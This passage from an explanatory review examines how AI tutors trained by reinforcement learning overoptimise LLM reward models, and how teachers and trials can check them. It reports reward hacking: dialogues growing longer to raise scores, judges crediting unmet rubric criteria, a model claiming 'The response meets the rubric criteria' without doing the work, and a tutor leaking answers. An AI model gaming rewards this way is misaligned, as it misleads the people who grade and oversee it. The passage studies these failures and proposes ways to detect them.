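The misplaced ranking of GPT-5.1 may have nothing to do with the tutor's training, because PEARL's reward model might have scored GPT-5.1's style too low from the start. Overoptimisation develops during training, and comparisons that use only the finished tutor can't show when an error appeared.

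Chang and colleagues also tested the tutor with two simulated students from other projects, and it beat the base model by 11.0 and 14.9 points. This is good evidence that the tutor hadn't merely adapted to one simulator. But the scores seem to come from PEARL's reward model again, so a tutor that had learned to exploit the reward model would also have scored well.

#### The longer dialogues

The plainest warning was the growth in PEARL's dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7 as reinforcement learning raised the score. Averaging the advantages and converting the rewards to discrete levels pushed the score higher still, but the dialogues remained at 15 rounds or more until the team penalised extra turns:

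penalised reward = ℓ + (r − ℓ) × 0.98^(extra turns)

Here r is the dialogue's reward on one dimension, and ℓ is the lower edge of its level. Extra turns are those beyond the shortest completed dialogue in the group. A reward of 0.9 represents the level from 0.8 to 1.0, so ten extra turns reduce it to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.82, or about 0.88. The reduction is tiny, but when all eight dialogues receive 0.9, it is the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. The reduced reward never drops below 0.8, so a long, excellent dialogue still scores higher than a short one that received 0.7.

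The penalty brought the length back down and raised the average score slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, but the guidance score fell from 93.3 to 88.6. Either the longer dialogues guided students better, or the reward model had been rewarding length. Chang and colleagues report no teacher comparison of the long and short versions, so we can't tell which, or whether the longer dialogues were worse overall.

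### Evidence from rubric-based training outside tutoring

Studies in medicine and science have tracked models more closely throughout training. These models write single answers rather than hold conversations, but their training works much as it does in PEARL, with an LLM judge applying a rubric.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. In medicine, the two judges' scores rose together until about step 240. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

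The size of the gap between two judges means little, because one may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Claude's own errors may have changed as the answers changed, but the late answers are evidence against this. Many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every late answer ran until it hit the length limit.

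#### Which new credits are false?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (May 2026) examined individual rubric criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At each checkpoint, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three models reject.

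With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures probably understate the problem, because a credit counted as false only if the whole panel rejected it.

A panel of language models can be wrong too, so the researchers compared its members with medical and science experts. The members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and has a maximum of 100. Human graders agree with one another about as well on similar tasks. A tutoring team could use a panel after checking it against teachers. The team would need to repeat that check on late dialogues, because a panel's agreement with teachers can weaken, as a reward model's can.

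The false credits followed a few patterns. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or were only roughly on topic, and it inferred claims that answers never made. The mix of these errors hardly changed during training, although their number grew. This suggests that the errors that will matter later are already present in small numbers at the start, so reading the reward model's few mistakes in the first check could be more useful than its agreement rate implies.

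Even with the stronger judge in the medical run, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions when it didn't use the rubric. When it did, it preferred the trained model's on 85.8%. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but worsened factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Training on such a rubric can make a model worse even if the judge applies it perfectly. So after training, teachers should say which dialogue they prefer overall before they see any rubric.

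#### Claims in place of content

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder trick. One of the study's models first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. The smaller model was then trained with reinforcement learning on science questions. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it described a derivation it hadn't given and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the answer full marks.

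By step 600, a search for phrases of this sort flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged ones, this time telling it not to give credit for such claims alone. The average over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and to 0.40 once the researchers had checked that the judge's supporting quotations were real. Since the unflagged responses kept their old scores, the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.54 in the first regrading.

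The search flagged only 1.7% of responses from a second model, which had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions instead of its finished answers. Regrading those responses lowered the model's average from 0.894 to 0.889. That small drop isn't separate evidence that its responses were free of tricks, because the other 98.3% weren't regraded and the search would have missed a different trick. In another run, the first method produced outlines that listed what to explain without explaining it, and the researchers needed a new rule to catch them.

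A tutor could similarly write "You've now worked out for yourself why we need twelfths" to a student who has only said "ok", and a judge checking for reflection might accept it. The regrading suggests that the same judge can often detect a trick once its instructions describe it, but somebody has to read the dialogues first to find out what to describe.

### Tutors judged by people who never see the reward

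Two projects asked people to evaluate a trained tutor without using the reward. In the StudentSim project, Yang and colleagues trained chess tutors by replaying a real player's bad move. The tutor explained the mistake, a simulated student chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better a chess engine rated the new move. The project compared three tutors that started from the same model. One trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, one trained with StudentSim, a simulator built from players' records, and one had no reinforcement learning.

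Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' explanations, without knowing the order in which the tutors appeared:

| Tutor | Explanations with no misleading error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did best on every measure. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate than the one with no reinforcement learning, but with 74 ratings per tutor, the difference is three explanations and could easily be chance.

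These results don't show that the more realistic student caused the gains, because the StudentSim reward also had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One penalised explanations for misdescribing the board, and the other checked for the intended teaching style. A reward based only on the student's next move can't penalise a false explanation that happens to lead to a good move, so the board check could account for much of the gain in accuracy. The style check could likewise account for much of the gain in personalisation.

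The Sherpa study was larger. Xu and colleagues rewarded their tutor for raising a simulated student's test results. Ninety-six teachers then compared the tutor's short replies with the base model's, in random order and without knowing which model had written which. In 960 judgements, they chose the trained tutor 728 times and the base model 187 times, with 45 ties. The trained tutor's win rate was 79.6% excluding ties, or 78.2% counting each tie as half a win.

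Of the 96 teachers, 87 chose the trained tutor more often than the base model, so a few enthusiasts can't explain the result. Two of the four kinds of help that students asked for had not come up in training, and the trained tutor's win rates on those were 80.4% and 76.4%, so familiarity with the requests can't explain the result either. Some teachers preferred the base model's replies because the trained tutor's explanations could be overwhelming.

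#### Why a better tutor doesn't validate the reward model

The teachers judged single replies to real students' messages, and Sherpa's reward never scored those replies, so their judgments do not establish that the reward is a good measure of teaching. Xu and colleagues do not report whether teachers comparing dialogues on the same problem prefer the ones that raise the simulated student's results most.

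A crude reward can improve a poor tutor. Suppose a base model usually gives the answer away, and the reward counts question marks. Training will first replace many of the answers with questions, and teachers will probably prefer the result. The reward becomes harmful only later, when the tutor asks enough questions and starts adding pointless ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed something similar. In their medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected 39% of the judge's new credits even at the start. Yet the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose until step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain but was still well above the untrained model's score. Comparing only the final and untrained models on HealthBench would have shown the overall improvement but not the decline after step 200.

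Other parts of the training can also produce the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, PEARL's tutor learned from 193,000 examples drawn from another model's tutoring dialogues. The teachers compared the finished tutor with the original base model, so their preference reflects both stages. The first stage contributed only 1.9 of the 13.3 points by the reward model's own scores, but Chang and colleagues don't report having teachers judge the two stages separately.

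### How to check again

A second check has to answer two questions: whether the tutor is still getting better, and whether the reward model can still rank the tutor's dialogues. Each needs its own pairs. Developers can save the tutor at several points in training, say every 100 steps, and have each saved version, or checkpoint, tutor the same simulated students on problems that it didn't train on. Teachers then compare three kinds of pairs:

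| Pair | What the teachers' choices measure |
|---|---|
| Two dialogues by the current version | Whether the reward model still ranks this tutor's dialogues as teachers do |
| One dialogue by the current version and one by the best earlier version | Whether the tutor is still improving |
| One of the current version's highest-scoring dialogues and one with an ordinary score | Whether the highest scores go to better teaching |

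Each check needs new pairs. The original 300 would give the same agreement as before, because neither those dialogues nor the reward model has changed. The teachers shouldn't know which version of the tutor wrote a dialogue, and mixing all three kinds in random order helps hide this.

High-scoring dialogues need their own group because a very high score usually reflects some luck or bias as well as quality. If true quality and the reward model's errors vary by the same amount and are unrelated, a dialogue that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average, and the other 5 points are error. Training makes such dialogues more common, so their faults give some warning of what the tutor will do next. But they aren't typical of the current tutor, so their agreement rate belongs on a separate line of the results.

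The team should write down the stopping rule before training starts. Otherwise, if the score is still climbing, they will explain away a bad result from the teachers. The score doesn't help in deciding when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or just before the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked long before.

A simple rule is to have teachers compare the current version with the best earlier one on 100 pairs, not counting ties. If the current version wins fewer than 50, the team stops training and goes back to the earlier version. If the current version's true win rate is 60%, the rule stops training by mistake about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, the rule lets training continue about 3% of the time. The rule is less reliable for small improvements. At a true win rate of 55%, it would wrongly stop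 training about 13% of the time. That error rate is acceptable if an overtrained tutor would be worse than a slightly undertrained one.

The rule should also cover the reward model. For example, the team might pause if agreement on pairs from the current version falls more than 10 percentage points below its starting level. With 100 pairs per check, a drop that large could happen fairly often by chance, so it makes sense to label another 100 pairs before concluding that the reward model has failed.

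**A sealed set** protects the final result from all these decisions. Choosing the best checkpoint favours a lucky one, just as choosing the best of 20 rubric versions does. With five equally good checkpoints and 100 pairs for each, the luckiest will look nearly 6 points better than it is. The team can have teachers label extra pairs from every checkpoint and leave those labels with an outsider until it has chosen a version. The set needs pairs from late checkpoints as well as early ones, because early pairs can't show habits the tutor hadn't yet learned.

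At the speed of the earlier study of shortened dialogues, two teachers would need 5 to 7 hours between them for each 100 pairs. Few teams could do that every 20 steps, but quicker measurements can show when to bring a check forward. A strong LLM judge from a different family can grade a sample regularly, as in Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also plot the length of the dialogues and count stock phrases. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to ask the teachers early, though it doesn't prove overoptimisation.

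If the check fails, the team can add a penalty for the fault, rewrite the rubric or retrain the reward model on the new expert labels. Any pairs used for this no longer count as held out. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a more general remedy, in which each training step ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria so that the model can't rely on easily satisfying any one of them. In science, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still declined from its peak. A repaired reward also needs another check, because a tutor that can no longer gain by adding turns may start to exploit a different bias.

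## Whether expert preference tracks student learning

Every check so far has used experienced teachers' choices as the standard. But teachers reading a transcript judge how the teaching looks, while tutoring is meant to help students learn. In the fractions example, the student who began with 3/7 might finish by writing 11/12 and "oh, I see now". A teacher can't tell from this whether the student could add 3/5 and 1/6 a week later. The reward model's score is therefore a stand-in for expert preference, which is itself a stand-in for learning.

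Of the 88 studies of AI tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported a later result for the learner or the task. Teaching can be rated well without improving those results. In one study they describe, two language-model agents ran a tutoring script that engaged students more than reading did, but the students showed no significant short-term advantage in learning.

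### Why ask teachers at all?

Teachers can spot a wrong calculation, a leaked answer or a discouraging tone within minutes and point to the message that contains it. Test results come later, don't identify the message at fault, and are noisy. If 66% of students solved a new problem after working with tutor A and 61% did after tutor B, researchers would need about 1,450 students per tutor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If teachers preferred A in 60% of comparisons, researchers would need about 200 comparisons for the same chance of detecting that preference.

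Test results are even less informative about a single pair of dialogues. If a different student works with each tutor, A's student alone succeeds in 26% of cases and B's alone in 21%. In the other 53%, both succeed or both fail.

Fast, cheap judgments don't help if they favour the wrong tutor. Developers can also reduce the noise by testing a simulated student many times, but a tutor can learn to exploit a simulated outcome. When TutorRL had no penalty for leaking answers, it did this by telling the student the answer. Two later projects tried to reward outcomes without encouraging leakage.

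### Rewarding a predicted correct answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, combined a prediction about the student with a judgment of the teaching. At points in MathDial's dialogues, they collected possible next replies from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two smaller models. A model called LLMKT predicted how likely the student was to respond correctly to each reply. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 10, using a rubric that covered accuracy, progress and guidance. The two were combined as

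score = λ × predicted correctness + (1 − λ) × rubric rating

with the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ normally set to 0.5. Two replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1 became a preference pair. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o's replies. They then trained it on 9,662 preference pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred replies more probable without needing a separate reward model.

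The average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after the trained model's replies, 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after the human tutors'. The trained model's rubric rating was 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

One example suggests where the improvement came from. In the problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained model asked the student only to find half of $50. Both replies got 10 on the rubric, but LLMKT predicted a 59% chance that the student would answer correctly after GPT-4o's reply and an 84% chance after the trained model's. With λ at 0.5, the trained model's reply scores 0.92 and GPT-4o's about 0.80, a difference due entirely to predicted correctness.

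The smaller question may well be better teaching here, since GPT-4o gave away half the solution. But a tutor can keep correct answers likely by asking for smaller and smaller steps, as in the earlier dialogue where the student reached 11/12 by practising little more than times tables. Scarlatos and colleagues report that their tutor's questions usually demanded more than simple arithmetic. Even so, a prediction about the next turn is weak evidence of what the student could do later without help.

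#### Asking people to predict the answer

The researchers also had two volunteer university students, rather than teachers, judge replies at 50 points in ten dialogues. At each point the volunteers saw replies from the human tutor, GPT-4o and the trained model, in random order and without labels. They ranked the replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, then rated them on the rubric:

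| Source of the reply | Average rank (1 is best) | Average rubric rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 2.12 | 7.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.13 | 8.07 |
| Trained model | 1.75 | 8.55 |

The trained model's lead was statistically significant on both measures, but the two volunteers barely agreed with each other. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.06 between them. Ignoring ties, they put two replies in the same order about 53% of the time. Their average τ with LLMKT was also low, at 0.08. On the rubric, their ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with each other and an average correlation of 0.27 with GPT-4o's.

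The trained model's replies may really be better, because an average can be right even when individual judgments are unreliable, as with the online educators in *PATS*. The low agreement is more worrying as evidence about learning, because the volunteers were asked directly which reply would lead the student to a correct answer, and their rankings were almost unrelated. LLMKT gave many of the replies nearly equal chances of success, so the task may have been hard for anyone, though experienced teachers might do better. No real student responded to these replies, so the study can't show whether the volunteers or LLMKT predicted better.

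### The same gain from telling and teaching

Macina and colleagues hide the tutor's messages during EDUARDO's test so that telling the student the answer won't raise the score. The simulated student attempts a new variant of the problem 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the dialogue. If the student has improved, the gain is

gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

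A student who goes from 4 correct attempts to 7 has a gain of (0.4375 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement.

The reward also has two pass-or-fail conditions: the tutor must make no factual errors and must not give away the solution. Without them, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues instead of 31%, with almost the same gain. A likely reason is that masking hides the tutor's words but not what the student copied from them. If the tutor explains how to turn 2/3 and 1/4 into twelfths and the student repeats the steps, the student can still follow those steps when trying 3/5 + 1/6.

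The gain also separated other tutors poorly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, gave away the solution in 93% of dialogues and still had a gain of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely gave it away. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, and call the gain a weak way to rank tutors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the teaching of the tutor trained with both checks at 3.66 out of 5, and that of the tutor trained without them at 2.80. Results from the MathTutorBench reward model were mixed. On MathDial conversations, it scored the first tutor's replies above the human teacher's 78% of the time, and the second tutor's 65% of the time. On conversations from Eedi, a British mathematics platform, the figures were 72% and 74%.

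The equal gains are better evidence of a weakness in the simulated test than of a mistake in teachers' view that handing over solutions does harm. A simulated student with its notes in front of it can use a copied method as easily as one it worked out, but a person may copy the steps without understanding them and forget them by the next lesson.

Developers who use an outcome reward still need expert judgment. Macina and colleagues had to add a rule about good teaching to the reward, and an LLM judge decides whether each dialogue meets it. Teachers need to check that judge's decisions.

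Teachers may also notice when the reward leaves out something valuable. In simulated continuations of TutorMoments sessions, the largest EDUARDO tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0% before training, but it never asked them to work independently. Independent work usually benefits students over several problems, and the reward covers only one. Teachers could miss this gap if they compared two dialogues by this tutor, because neither would include independent work.

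### Trials with real students

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When they got the first question in a unit wrong, 91 students received a prewritten hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor alone or to Google's LearnLM supervised by a human tutor, who could approve, edit or replace each of its messages before the student saw it.

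| Result after help | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the next unit's first question correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students nearly always corrected their mistake after either kind of tutoring, so the two differed little in immediate success. They differed more on the next topic, where students tutored by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve the new problem. Under the team's statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, and Eedi says the trial is not definitive proof.

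The result also reflects the work of both LearnLM and its supervisors, who approved 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3% of edits), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had run out of patience. In interviews, some tutors said they had learned new ways of teaching from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial may have understated LearnLM's advantage.

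The platform recorded both the supervisors' decisions and the students' later answers, but the main results don't connect them. A simple correlation could mislead, because supervisors may edit more when a student is struggling, which would make edits look harmful even if they helped. Students also never saw the rejected drafts, so the trial can't show whether those drafts would have taught them less. When a supervisor cut short a series of questions, the student may have avoided pointless frustration or lost useful practice.

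#### Less favourable results

*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) announced a study that found AI mathematics teaching was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reported that one AI tool had struggled to give students high-quality feedback. Poor feedback could plausibly explain the weaker teaching, but an overall comparison between AI and human tutors can't show that it did.

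A trial by Megan Ennion at Cambridge's Faculty of Education also favoured human teachers. *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes randomly assigning students at a sixth-form college to a human teacher, a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo, or internet resources. Students with the teacher solved the most mathematics problems, which were designed to be above their expected level, according to Xinhua's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), which gives results for 149 students. After the second round, however, students with the AI tutor reported more effort than those with the teacher. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group reported feeling stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the internet group.

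The number of problems students solved in this trial measures how well they did with help, rather than what they could later do alone. This finding therefore doesn't directly contradict the LearnLM result, which came from a new topic, with younger students and a supervised AI tutor. Ennion recorded the conversations with both the AI tutor and the teacher, so experts could rate them, but the reported results compare the three groups and don't link ratings of individual dialogues to learning.

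A teacher's preference between two transcripts also can't show whether students will use the tutor. *One Click Away* reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo set to coach rather than give answers. Their mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small gain. But the median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised, and many of the messages were bare answers. In every transcript they read, teachers might rightly prefer a tutor that withholds answers, but that tutor can do little for a student who stops messaging it.

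### A study that would link the two

One way to test whether teachers' preferences track learning is to randomise which reply a student receives. During a real tutoring session, the AI tutor drafts two replies, both accurate and safe to send, and the platform sends one at random. Experienced teachers later choose the better draft without knowing which one the student saw or how the student did. Researchers then compare students who received the preferred reply with those who received the other one. Because the assignment was random, stronger students shouldn't be concentrated in either group.

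The main outcome should be whether students can solve a new problem alone, preferably some days later. A single reply will probably have a small effect. If the preferred replies raised later success from 60% to 63%, the study would need about 4,100 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Whole dialogues probably have larger effects, and reward models like the one in PEARL score whole dialogues. Researchers can't randomise a finished dialogue, but they can randomly assign students to different tutors for a term and measure what they learn. Teachers would then compare dialogues on the same problem by students with similar earlier test scores. This would show whether the tutors teachers prefer are also the ones whose students learn most. With only a handful of tutors the answer would be imprecise, so researchers should also check whether preferred dialogues predict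 better results among students of the same tutor.

Some teachers should read versions of the dialogues that stop before the student's final answer. Otherwise they may prefer one because the student succeeded, and that student might have done well on the later test with any tutor.

The results should be reported as differences in test success, because pairwise agreement would be low even if the teachers were right. Suppose the teachers in the earlier example always chose the dialogue by tutor A, the more effective tutor. Their choices would match the test results in only about 55% of the pairs where one student succeeded and the other failed.

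Scoring the same dialogues with the reward model would take little extra work and would show whether its scores predict learning better or worse than teachers' choices do. This matters when the two differ, because the reward model could, in principle, be closer to what helps students.

Existing projects collect some of the necessary data. Khan Academy tracks whether students solve the next problem on the same skill without Khanmigo's help, and automatically rates how actively they engage in the conversation. Teachers could compare a sample of those conversations. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered a larger Eedi trial that compares AI-supported tutoring with human tutors and uses a standardised mathematics test as its main outcome. If teachers also compared the dialogues blind, the trial could test whether their preferences track student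 learning over a longer period.

Researchers would need to repeat such a study with different students and subjects. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In one, a little AI-powered mathematics practice may have helped struggling middle-school students. In the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades. Teachers' preferences might similarly predict learning well in one of these settings and poorly in the other.
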